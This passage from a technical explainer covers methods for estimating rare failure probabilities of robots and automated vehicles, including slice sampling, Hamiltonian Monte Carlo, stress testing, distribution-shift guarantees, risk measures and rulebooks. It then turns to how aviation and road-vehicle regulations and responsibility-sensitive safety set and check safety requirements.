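Markov chain Monte Carlo samples from the failure distribution without needing its rescaling constant. In its simplest form, the method starts from a disturbance sequence that causes a failure and makes a small random change. If the new sequence doesn't cause a failure, the method keeps the old one. If the new sequence does cause a failure, the method accepts it with probability p(new)/p(old), or always if it is more probable than the old one. In the long run, the chain visits each kind of failure in proportion to its probability.

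Such a chain shows what the failures look like but not how often they happen, because the constant cancels out of the ratio. Combining the chain with splitting makes it possible to estimate how often they happen. Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2022) did this for robots with bell-curve noise in *Elliptical Slice Sampling for Probabilistic Verification of Stochastic Systems*. They used levels that each contain about half the probability of the previous one, so a failure probability of one in a million takes about 20 levels.

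To sample within each level, the program mixes a noise sequence x₀ that already reaches the level with a fresh random draw x₁. The mixtures x₀ cos θ + x₁ sin θ form an ellipse as the angle θ varies, and the program picks a random point from the parts of the ellipse that reach the level. If the robot's motion is linear and its obstacles have straight edges, a formula gives the ends of those parts exactly, so the program never has to reject a sample.

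*Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to black-box simulators, where the program has to estimate the useful parts of the ellipse by running the simulator at several angles. The table compares results from both papers with plain sampling.

| System | Slice sampling | Plain sampling | Cost, slice and plain |
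|---|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, 1-second steps | 7.43% | 7.66% | 25 s and 13 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, 0.1-second steps | 0.83% | 1.2% | 110 s and 327 s |
| Robot with two obstacles and two goals | 0.027% in one run | about 0.005% | 333 s and 626 s |
| Car with noisy lidar | 0.5% | 0.4% | 13,449 simulations each |
| Plane landing on a wire, uncertain start | 0.85% | 0.60% | 8,880 simulations each |
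| Plane landing on a wire, noisy control surface | 0.026% | 0.13% | 18,189 and 50,000 simulations |

Slice sampling was slower when failures were common. It should help most with the two-goal robot, whose failures are the rarest. The formula for this case requires the robot always to avoid both obstacles and, whenever it is at the first goal, to reach the second within a quarter of a second. The figure of 0.005 per cent for plain simulation is inferred from 100 batches of 10,000 simulations run by Scher and colleagues, in which 60 per cent of the batches contained no failure. If the failure probability were 0.027 per cent, as the single slice-sampling run estimated, only about 7 per cent of the batches would have contained none. That estimate therefore seems to be about five times too high, while the lowest of their estimates was 0.001 per cent.

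The lidar car had to reach a set score, which usually meant not crashing, and was not allowed to stay below 18 metres per second for more than five steps in a row. Its noise consisted of 48,000 numbers, one for each of 240 laser beams at 200 time steps. The method worked with that many dimensions, but plain sampling did about as well with the same number of simulations. Scher and colleagues chose cases common enough to check by plain sampling, so the comparison shows little about how many simulations the method would save on truly rare failures.

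*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a faster kind of chain that calculates which changes to the disturbances bring the system closer to failure. This requires a differentiable simulator and a smooth measure of the distance to failure, because a result of only "failure" or "no failure" doesn't indicate which changes bring the system closer to failing.

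| System | Failure | Share of failures, plain sampling | Share of failures, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network balancing a pendulum | tilts by 0.5 radians or more | 0.3% | 98% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian crossing | any collision | 0.05% | 78% |
| Lunar lander with noisy sensors | lands faster than 6 m/s | 0.003% | 16% |

Only the plain-sampling column estimates a failure probability, which for the lander is about one failure in 30,000 simulations. It is unclear how much faster the method found failures than plain sampling did. The published number of failures per second gives a factor of 2 to 9, but dividing the number of failures by the total running time gives a factor of roughly 30 to nearly 200.

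Hamiltonian Monte Carlo found failures that plain sampling missed. At the crossing, all the collisions that plain sampling found came from sensor noise. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also found collisions in which the pedestrian changed direction, including some where the car had stopped and the pedestrian walked into it.

### Adaptive stress testing and the likeliest failure

Warner and colleagues used adaptive stress testing to find the truck collisions that plain sampling had missed. This method uses rewards to steer a learning algorithm towards likely failures. The algorithm receives a large reward for causing a failure. If the run ends safely, it receives a penalty that depends on how far the run was from a failure. At every step, the reward also includes the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance the algorithm chose. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's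 probability, so among failures, the most likely one earns the highest total reward.

The probability of the likeliest failure can be far below the total probability of failure. Suppose a drone can collide at any of 1,000 steps, with probability one in a million at each, and a collision ends the flight. The likeliest failure has a probability of one in a million, while the total probability of failure is about one in a thousand. Comparing two systems by their likeliest failures can also rank them in the wrong order. A system with one possible failure of probability one in a million is safer than a system with 100 possible failures of probability one in ten million each, but its likeliest failure is ten times as probable.

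If disturbances vary continuously, the most likely failure has only a probability density, which depends on the units of measurement. In the bell-curve example, the most likely failure is a disturbance of 4.5, with a density of about 0.000016. Measuring the disturbance in units half as large would halve the density, but the failure probability would still be 3.4 in a million.

The most likely failure is a good place to centre a proposal distribution. The normal distribution that reduced the number of draws needed from 580 million to 10,000 was centred there.

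### How an estimate can be too low

Suppose the same system also fails if the disturbance is below −4. That adds about 32 in a million, so the true failure probability is about 35 in a million. An engineer who knows only about failures above 4.5 and centres the proposal there will practically never draw a value below −4. The estimate will be 3.4 in a million, about a tenth of the true value, with a standard error of 2.3 per cent. The standard error doesn't reveal the mistake because it is calculated from the weights of the observed draws, which don't include the enormous weights that draws below −4 would have.

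Splitting can miss failures that give no warning. Suppose a car collides once in a million runs because it gradually drifts into a barrier, and ten times in a million because its camera suddenly freezes. The program keeps the runs that come closest to the barrier, so it finds the first kind of collision. Just before the camera freezes, the car may be far from everything, so the program has probably discarded that run several levels earlier. The estimate will be close to one in a million instead of eleven. Scher and colleagues warn that their method may work badly if failures are abrupt and sparse, or if a tiny change in the noise produces a completely different trajectory.

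A chain can also get stuck in one kind of failure. This may explain why slice sampling gave a fifth of the plain estimate for the plane with a noisy control surface. The sampled failures all shared a negative disturbance 0.21 seconds into the flight, as expected from a chain confined to one region. Scher and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

Estimates can also go wrong when samples come from a fitted distribution instead of the system itself. Scher and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot driving among trees, which took about 15 seconds per run. They fitted a multidimensional bell curve to the resulting trajectories and sampled from that instead of the simulator. After 24 levels without a collision, they concluded that the probability of hitting a tree was below about one in 17 million. But a modest number of ordinary runs gives very little information about the extreme tails of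 a distribution, so this figure depends mostly on the assumption that the tails follow a bell curve.

### Checks

The simplest check is to repeat the calculation from different starting points. A large spread between the answers suggests they may be unreliable. Delecki and colleagues ran 10 to 30 separate chains for each system to reach different kinds of failure, but the number of chains that reach each kind does not measure its probability. In the example of the robot with two goals, the robot hit an obstacle in about four failures for each one in which it didn't reach the second goal in time. Scher and colleagues recovered this ratio on average over 100 repetitions, but some individual runs produced more missed goals than collisions.

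To check an importance sampling estimate, an engineer can average the weights of all the draws, including those that didn't fail. The expected average is 1. With the bell curve centred at 4.5, the average usually comes out far below 1, because the draws miss most of the original distribution. This doesn't prove that the estimate is wrong, but it shows that there could be failures in regions the draws missed. Drawing some of the samples from the original distribution limits the error that such failures can cause. If a tenth of the samples come from there, no weight can exceed 10.

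The equivalent for splitting is to count how many of the original trajectories still have descendants at the last level. If all the final failures descend from one or two, the effective sample is tiny. Innes and Ramamoorthy found that discarding too many or too few trajectories at each stage often left all the remaining ones with identical robustness, so the method could not continue.

Researchers can also test a method on a problem with a known answer. Scher and colleagues used a problem with two separate failure regions and a total failure probability of 3.6 in a million, and their samples reached both regions.

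Scher and colleagues prove an error bound for linear systems. With ten levels, 250 independent samples per level and a probability of at least one half at each level, the chance that the estimate is more than double the true probability is at most 0.25 per cent. This bound limits overestimates, but the dangerous error is an underestimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy point to newer "certifiable" versions of importance sampling, which bound the error for a given number of samples.

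Plain sampling is the most independent check because it doesn't depend on assumptions about where the failures are. The slice-sampling estimate for the plane predicted 13 failures in 50,000 plain simulations, but there were about 65. The check gets weaker as the claimed probability gets smaller. If the estimate is one in a billion, three million plain simulations without a failure would rule out only a true probability more than 1,000 times higher.

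## What does a failure probability leave out?

Even an exact failure probability, with no sampling error at all, describes only one distribution of weather, traffic and other people's behaviour. Suppose a car fails in 0.01 per cent of ordinary trips and 5 per cent of snowy ones. If 0.1 per cent of trips are snowy, its failure probability is

0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00015,

well within a limit of 0.001. If the operator expands to a colder city where 2 per cent of trips are snowy, the same car has a failure probability of

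0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0011,

which is seven times as high and over the limit.

Tests in the warmer city would give little warning. A test that allows no failures in 2,995 trips there would include about three snowy trips, and the car would pass it 64 per cent of the time.

An engineer who knows that snow matters can estimate the failure probability in snow separately and recalculate the total for each city. This requires enough snowy trips to make the estimate, and it works only for conditions that somebody thought to separate.

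### Guarantees for a set of distributions

A different remedy is to require that the limit hold for every distribution close to the sampled one. A common measure of closeness is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the failure probability is p under the sampled distribution, it is at most p + ε under any distribution within a distance of ε.

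The two cities' shares of snowy trips differ by 0.019, so the cities are at most 0.019 apart. The colder city is therefore guaranteed a failure probability of at most about 0.019, which is 17 times the true value. The guarantee is this loose because it covers the case where every extra snowy trip fails, and only 5 per cent of them do.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) builds this allowance into conformal prediction. In the earlier flight example, the predicted robustness was 60 feet and the 190th smallest of 199 past errors was 45 feet, so the robustness guaranteed at 95 per cent was 15 feet. To cover every distribution within 0.03 of the sampled one, the engineer raises the level from 95 to 98 per cent and uses the 196th smallest error. If that error is 58 feet, the guaranteed robustness falls to 2 feet.

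At a distance of 0.05, the engineer would need an error larger than any of the 199, so no finite bound would be safe. In general, there is no useful guarantee once the distance reaches the permitted failure probability. If that probability is 0.001, allowing for a distance of 0.0009 raises the minimum number of trajectories from 999 to 9,999, and at a distance of 0.001 no number is enough.

The experiments used a much looser limit of 20 per cent. In one, a simulated F-16 had to stay at least 60 feet above the ground. Zhao and colleagues took a single simulated flight and added random noise to the height at each time step, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration data and 3.5 feet in deployment. When they predicted the robustness of the whole formula directly, only the corrected method reached the required 80 per cent coverage. Another version bounds each predicate at each moment,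 so an operator can see which part of the formula may be violated. It reached 80 per cent even without the correction, because its bounds are more conservative.

Zhao and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that carries a box past a human inspector and must move slowly near the inspector. In deployment, the range of starting positions for the box shifted by one centimetre in each of two directions. The version with separate predicates again exceeded 80 per cent. But they excluded runs in which the arm failed to grasp the box, so the result does not cover a shift that causes such failures.

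Zhao and colleagues (2025) extend the method to drone swarms, where one hostile drone can change the distribution for all the others. Their test swarm flew among 14 obstacles, and its reference speed dropped from 6 in the calibration data to 5.9 in deployment. All of these shifts are mild compared with the shift that snow would cause.

### Choosing the distance

To estimate the distance for the robot arm, Zhao and colleagues drew 800 runs from each distribution and compared smoothed histograms of the prediction errors. The estimates were 0.051 for the direct method and 0.076 for the version with separate predicates. They made these estimates only to validate their algorithms. An engineer with 800 runs from the real deployment could calibrate on those runs and would not need the correction. In practice, as the 2025 paper acknowledges, the distance is often unknown beforehand and is treated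 as a tuning parameter.

An engineer can sometimes bound the distance without any deployment data. The two squares of starting positions for the box overlap by about 90 per cent, so the distance is at most about 0.10 if nothing else changes.

The F-16 is a harder case. Zhao and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.142 between the prediction errors, which is below the permitted 0.2. The distance between the distributions of whole flights is at least 0.46, because small differences in noise add up over 106 time steps, and a bound based on that figure would guarantee nothing. The method can use the smaller distance because it needs only the errors to be close. But the errors depend on the prediction program as well as the aircraft, so the engineer cannot get a usable number directly from knowing how noisy the real flights will be.

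### How bad are the failures?

A delivery robot that touches a kerb in 1 per cent of trajectories has the same failure probability as one that hits a person at speed in 1 per cent. Robustness can distinguish them, but not if it measures distance to the nearest object, which is about zero in both cases. If the requirement is instead that the speed of any contact stay at or below 0.1 metres per second, a trajectory without contact has a robustness of 0.1, touching a kerb at 0.6 metres per second gives −0.5, and hitting a person at 10.1 metres per second gives −10.

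Lindemann and colleagues reverse the sign of the robustness to make it a cost, and then summarise the worst part of its distribution in two ways:

- The value at risk at level β is the smallest number that the cost stays at or below with probability at least β.
- The conditional value at risk at level β is the average cost over the worst 1 − β of trajectories.

For a cost Z, the exact definition of the conditional value at risk is the minimum over all numbers a of

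a + E[max(Z − a, 0)]/(1 − β).

| Measure of cost | Robot that touches a kerb | Robot that hits a person |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 1% | 1% |
| Mean | −0.094 | 0.001 |
| Value at risk, 95% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Value at risk, 99.5% | 0.5 | 10 |
| Conditional value at risk, 95% | 0.02 | 1.92 |

The worst 5 per cent of the first robot's trajectories are the 1 per cent that fail and 4 per cent that don't, so its conditional value at risk is (0.01 × 0.5 − 0.04 × 0.1)/0.05 = 0.02.

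The value at risk at 95 per cent is the same for both robots because their failures are rarer than 5 per cent. Limiting it is close to setting an ordinary probability limit with a margin added. If the value at risk is below zero, at least 95 per cent of trajectories are acceptable, but the other 5 per cent can be arbitrarily bad. The conditional value at risk also depends on how bad those 5 per cent are.

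### Four lane-keeping controllers

Lindemann and colleagues tried these measures on four neural network controllers that steered a simulated car through a double left turn. They ran each one 1,000 times from random starting positions, with noise in the steering. The two best controllers had full information about the car's state. One learned to imitate an expert controller, and the other learned a barrier function from the expert's drives. The values in the table are upper bounds at 99 per cent confidence.

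| Requirement | Controller | Runs that complied | Mean cost | Value at risk, 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within 2.25 m of the path | Imitation | 97.5% | −0.248 | −0.168 |
| | Barrier | 86.3% | −0.375 | 0.135 |
| The same, after the first 10 seconds | Imitation | 97.5% | −0.254 | −0.168 |
| | Barrier | 100% | −0.810 | −0.944 |
| After drifting over 1.25 m, steer back within 2 seconds | Imitation | 100% | −0.517 | −0.580 |
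| | Barrier | 100% | −0.553 | −0.470 |

For the first requirement, the barrier controller had the better mean, although it failed more than five times as often. All of its failures came in the first ten seconds, while it was still recovering from a bad starting position.

Neither controller failed at steering back, so the observed failure rate does not distinguish them. The imitation controller has the better value at risk at the 85 and 90 per cent levels, and the barrier controller has the better one at 95 per cent. The result at 95 per cent is weaker than it looks, because the published formula adds about 5.15 percentage points to the level to allow for sampling error with 1,000 runs. This takes the level above 100 per cent, so the formula gives no finite bound, and the published figures appear to be the worst of the sampled runs. About 60 more runs would have been enough for a finite bound.

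Conditional value at risk needs far more data. For the imitation controller and the first requirement, the bounds at 85 per cent were −2.35 and 1.44 metres. Lindemann and colleagues had limited the cost to between −2.25 and 1.25 metres, so these bounds ruled out no possible values. Their formula implies that it would take about 230,000 runs to bring the upper bound within 0.1 metres of the estimate. They call the bounds very conservative and omit the measure for the other requirements.

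### Whose risk, and which rule?

An average failure probability also doesn't show who is exposed to the risk. Suppose a tenth of a car's trips pass a school, and the car fails on 0.55 per cent of those trips and 0.05 per cent of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.1 per cent, so it meets a limit of 0.1 per cent even though a trip past the school is 11 times as likely to fail as any other. Applying the same limit separately to the school trips would rule this out, but each group with its own limit needs another 2,995 failure-free trajectories.

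A penalty based on contact speed also doesn't distinguish a person from a dustbin. Rulebooks address this by keeping rules separate and ranking them. Each rule scores a trajectory by how badly it violates that rule, with zero meaning full compliance. One rule may outrank another, as avoiding collisions outranks using the indicators correctly. Two rules may also rank equally, or the rulebook's author may choose not to compare them, as with the safety of property and the safety of animals. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it scores better.

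Rulebooks were originally a way to judge a drive afterwards, when everyone's behaviour was known. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, March 2026) adapted them to planning. Each rule has a threshold and its own risk measure, such as the mean, the worst case or the value at risk. A plan's score on a rule is the amount by which its risk exceeds the threshold, so all plans below the threshold are equally good on that rule, and lower-ranked rules can determine which is better.

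In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. One of them will step into the road with probability 0.001, whatever the car does. Others may take braking as an invitation to cross. Avoiding collisions is the top priority, followed by lane keeping, then traffic flow and comfort.

| Car's action | Probability of a collision | Impact speed | Cost under other rules |
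|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its speed | 0.001 | 15 m/s | none |
| Slow gently | 0.010 | 13.2 m/s | slight delay to traffic |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | – | delay and discomfort |
| Swerve by 1 metre | 0 | – | leaves its lane |

If the rulebook allows a collision probability of 0.001, the car keeps its speed. With any stricter limit, it brakes hard or swerves, depending on whether the lane rule allows a deviation of one metre. If the rulebook instead limits the worst impact to 14 metres per second and allows no deviation from the lane, the car slows gently, which makes a collision ten times as likely but the impact slightly slower.

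Wongpiromsarn concludes that no action is best under every risk measure, and that the rulebook is valuable because it explains a choice. Somebody still has to choose the ranks, measures and thresholds, and the explanation is only as good as the model. Swerving looks free of risk in the example because there is no oncoming traffic, but in the real crash in Romania that inspired it, a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

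Rulebooks can also leave a planner with several plans it cannot compare, as Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*. They rank every rule strictly above or below every other. When a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane and no plan satisfies all the rules, their planner can break the lane rule to get past and then return, instead of waiting forever.

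Adding up the violations with weights is simpler, but Halder and colleagues object that suitable weights vary between scenarios and are easy to misread. Their planner rounds each violation to one of a few fixed levels and combines the levels into a single number, with the most important rule in the leading digits, which a standard optimiser can minimise. Differences too small to change a level don't affect that number.

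### Worst cases and likelihoods

In the pedestrian example, keeping speed only just meets the limit of 0.001, and it would not if the probability that somebody steps out regardless were 0.0011. Telling those two values apart would take several hundred thousand observed encounters, and the probability might be different on the next street. Past frequencies are even less useful against an opponent, because a hostile drone can choose exactly the manoeuvre that used to be rare.

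This is the main argument for worst-case requirements. They need a list of possible events but not their probabilities, so they hold no matter how often each event occurs.

Such a list can forbid almost everything useful. A person standing at the kerb can step out at any moment. If that may happen when a car is half a metre away, and the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared with no reaction time, it must pass at no more than 2.8 metres per second, or about 10 km/h. If the person may step out directly in front of the bumper, the car must not move at all, so no car could use an ordinary street.

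Engineers therefore leave some events off the list, for example by assuming that nobody steps out less than ten metres ahead. When they leave out an event because it is rare, they are judging its probability without giving a number that others can check.

One compromise is to apply the probability limit to every distribution within a chosen distance of the assumed one. A distance of zero gives an ordinary probability limit. At a distance of 1, the set contains every distribution, including one that always produces a failure if any failure is possible, so a limit below 100 per cent can be met only if no possible trajectory fails.

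A cautious upper bound on a single probability is often enough. Suppose the evidence supports only the claim that a pedestrian steps out regardless with probability at most 0.005. Keeping speed may then break the failure limit of 0.001, but braking to a stop meets it for every probability up to 0.005. The engineer needs evidence only for the upper bound, but the car will often stop for people who would not have stepped out.

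## Which kind of requirement do aviation and road-vehicle rules set?

Most regulators use both worst-case requirements and probability limits. Aviation's best-known safety figure is a probability limit, but it comes with a rule about single failures that applies almost regardless of how unlikely they are. Road-vehicle rules mostly list situations in which a car must not collide, and contain much less about how often it may cause harm overall.

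### One in a billion per flight hour

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how a manufacturer can show that the systems of a large aeroplane comply with US airworthiness rules. It is guidance, so a manufacturer may propose another method. It grades failure conditions, such as the loss of all flight controls, by their worst effects.

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, on the order of |
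|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less (no calculation needed) |
| Major | physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | several deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last figure dates from the certification of Concorde. British officials wanted the total probability of all catastrophic failure conditions to be at most 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, but found it impractical to analyse every hazard together. They assumed that an aeroplane has no more than 100 such conditions and gave each an equal share of the total. By the union bound, the total stays within 10⁻⁷ even if the failures are related. If an aeroplane had 300 such conditions, the total could reach 3 × 10⁻⁷.

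The FAA also expresses the limit in words, saying that nobody should expect the condition to occur during the working life of all aeroplanes of the type. Suppose 1,000 aeroplanes each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours altogether. A condition at the limit would have about a 9 per cent chance of occurring in that time, which fits the description. A hundred such conditions would cause nine catastrophes on average.

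Aviation rules also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable it is. This is an all-trajectories requirement on flights with one failure. A valve that fails once in a trillion hours easily meets the limit of 10⁻⁹, but it violates this rule if its failure alone would bring the aeroplane down. The FAA may still take probability into account and accept a single failure that is physically implausible, or one that is catastrophic only in extremely rare conditions.

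Most of the calculations therefore concern combinations of failures. If a backup has failed unnoticed with probability 1/1,000, and the main system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the rate at which both fail is 10⁻⁹ per hour. This calculation assumes the failures are independent, so the FAA asks for separate studies of fires, maintenance errors and other causes that could disable both systems.

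Meeting the number is also not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur. One well-documented incident can therefore undermine a calculation.

### Why testing can't show the figure for software

The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical. For the software in these systems, it recommends development assurance, a controlled process of writing, reviewing and verifying requirements and code that gets stricter as the possible consequences of a failure get worse. The process is meant to reduce errors, but it doesn't measure how often the remaining errors cause a failure.

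Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain why very low failure probabilities are so hard to measure. Suppose a flight computer has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is then about 10¹⁰ hours. A single test computer would run for 1.1 million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 of them would need 114 years. A limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour is ten times looser, but testing 10,000 computers would still take more than 11 years.

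Testing still takes impractically long if programmers fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, the failure probability of a program fell from 0.98 to about 0.0008 per input as programmers removed its first few bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to these figures and found that the program would reach the required level after 23 bugs were removed. Even if the trend held that far, finding the 23rd bug at ten inputs per second would take about 340,000 years.

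Another approach is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, the probability of such a failure is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without assuming independence, Butler and Finelli can say only that this probability is between zero and about 10⁻².

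Programs written by different people to solve the same problem also can't safely be assumed to fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. Testing would miss rarer coincidences. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence could underestimate the risk by a factor of hundreds.

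Slow systems are an exception. A program that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could be tested to this standard in about 16 months. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs per second, so this exception doesn't help them. The rare-event methods described earlier don't obviously help either, because a software bug may produce no warning signs for a search or splitting algorithm to follow.

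Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a weaker requirement or give up confirming the strict one by experiment. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, however, that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its strictest level, while recognising that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

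### Collisions that a car must avoid

United Nations Regulation 157 (2020), in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself along a motorway with a driver ready to take over. Its general rule, quoted in WordDisk's *Collision avoidance features*, is that the system must not cause "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions. Nobody can check a recording against that rule without definitions of those terms, so the regulation adds duties for particular situations, such as when the vehicle ahead brakes or another vehicle cuts in.

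The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) takes a similar approach to fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles. When another vehicle cuts in, the shuttle must avoid a collision if the time to collision is at least

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2.

Here v is the shuttle's closing speed, β its braking deceleration, ρ the delay before it brakes, and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. Eliminating a speed difference v by braking requires a distance of v²/(2β), which would take v/(2β) seconds to cover at speed v. The other terms account for the delay and the gradual build-up of braking.

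If v is 50 km/h, β is 6 metres per second squared, ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds, the threshold is 1.41 seconds. If passengers are standing, the regulation assumes gentler braking of 2.4 metres per second squared, and the threshold rises to 3.05 seconds. So if a van cuts in two seconds before a collision would occur, a shuttle has to avoid it when its passengers are seated and belted, but may hit it without breaching this duty when passengers are standing.

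As a formula, the duty is roughly

□((cut-in ∧ visible ∧ time to collision ≥ threshold) → no collision with that vehicle),

where "visible" means that the shuttle could see the other vehicle for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. Each recording satisfies or violates the formula. But the regulation applies it to every such cut-in, whatever the weather, which makes it an all-trajectories claim about a limited set of situations. On ice, where the shuttle might manage only 2 metres per second squared, it would need about 3.7 seconds instead of 1.41. The manufacturer would have to make it drive more slowly or exclude ice from its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to operate.

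Some requirements also depend on the severity of a collision. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at 5 km/h or less. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle only has to reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

Approval authorities can't test every permitted combination of speed, distance and weather, so they run selected scenarios and also examine the manufacturer's simulations, documents and safety management. A successful run on a test track checks only a single trajectory, so the rest of the evidence has to support the claim that the system is safe across all the permitted conditions.

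For automated valet parking, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) replaced these thresholds with a stricter duty. The car must avoid all collisions with people or objects that cut in, cross or are already in its path in the direction of driving, and it may not exceed 30 km/h. Read literally, this duty would limit the car to about 8 km/h where a person could step out one metre ahead, assuming the braking figures above.

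The tests cover only part of the duty to avoid all collisions. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" in up to eight kinds of location, including behind a curve and on a ramp, and the car has to stop. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A car could therefore pass the tests and still violate the duty by hitting something smaller.

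### A death rate for a fleet

A footnote in the 2022 regulation also gives a figure for overall risk. It suggests "an indicative aggregated acceptance criteria of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation" for bringing automated vehicles to market, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The figure is not binding, and manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations.

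If a million vehicles each drive for 400 hours a year, the expected number of deaths at that rate is

10⁻⁷ × 1,000,000 × 400 = 40 per year.

A coach crash that kills 20 people counts 20 times, so the measure takes some account of severity.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to how the draft regulation handled such benchmarks. It warned that basing them on decades-old national accident data could reduce safety, and asked for criteria stricter than current performance. A fixed rate per hour can become too lenient as ordinary vehicles get safer.

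A rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is also hard to check. By the zero-failure rule, confirming it at 95 per cent confidence takes about 30 million hours without a death. The EU scheme for small series allows at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving 400 hours a year, would take 50 years to drive that long. Any claim to meet the figure at the time of approval therefore has to rest on simulations, less serious crashes and assumptions about how these relate to deaths.

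Other rules do not prescribe a universal rate. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera mistakes a white lorry for the sky. It requires manufacturers to set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and to choose validation targets. Comparing two manufacturers' claims of compliance therefore requires comparing their criteria first.

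The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers", which is a stricter benchmark than the average driver. Under the Act, a vehicle travels legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This requirement limits the probability of violating a logical rule and has the form P≤ε [◇ infraction], but the Act specifies neither ε nor the length of the journey.

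The UN's forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted broader guidelines for automated driving in 2024 and set June 2026 as its target for a binding regulation. The guidelines combine a documented safety case with audits, tests and monitoring on the road.

### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that counting miles driven cannot establish safety. They estimate that human driving causes about one death per million hours and suggest that the public will expect machines to cause one per billion hours. Confirming that rate would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the test would have to start again with each new version of the software.

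Their target is 100 times stricter than the EU's indicative figure. For the EU figure, the 30 million hours are about 900 million miles at 30 miles per hour, a little over three times what Waymo had driven by June 2026. So whether statistics need too many miles depends heavily on the target. The objection about new software applies to both targets.

As an alternative, they propose responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of rules that define when a car has behaved properly. One rule concerns the distance to the vehicle ahead. Let v be the car's speed and v′ the speed of the vehicle ahead. The car responds after time ρ, during which it might accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. The vehicle ahead brakes at no more than b′. The minimum safe distance is

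vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v′²/(2b′),

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose both vehicles travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and b′ = 8 metres per second squared. The vehicle ahead stops in 56 metres. The car behind covers 31 metres and reaches 32 metres per second before it responds, then needs another 128 metres to stop. The safe distance is therefore about 103 metres.

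If the distance becomes too short, for example because someone cuts in, the car breaks the rule only if it then fails to respond properly. For a car following another in the same lane, a simplified version is "whenever the distance has been unsafe for the past second, the car is braking at 4 metres per second squared or harder". Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019) encoded the RSS rules in STL, so a program can check them on each trajectory.

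Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examine how such calculations depend on slopes, friction and differences between vehicles. Changing only the braking assumptions in the example gives these distances:

| Braking of the car behind, at least | Braking of the vehicle ahead, at most | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 103 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 60 m |
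| 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 145 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 114 m |

Cautious values for the assumptions in RSS make a vehicle leave gaps that other drivers will keep filling, while less cautious values permit collisions when a vehicle ahead with unusually good brakes stops suddenly. Supporters can reply that every driver makes such assumptions and that RSS at least lets regulators inspect them. The standard IEEE 2846 lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model should consider but leaves the values to others, who must still judge how often traffic will be worse than assumed.

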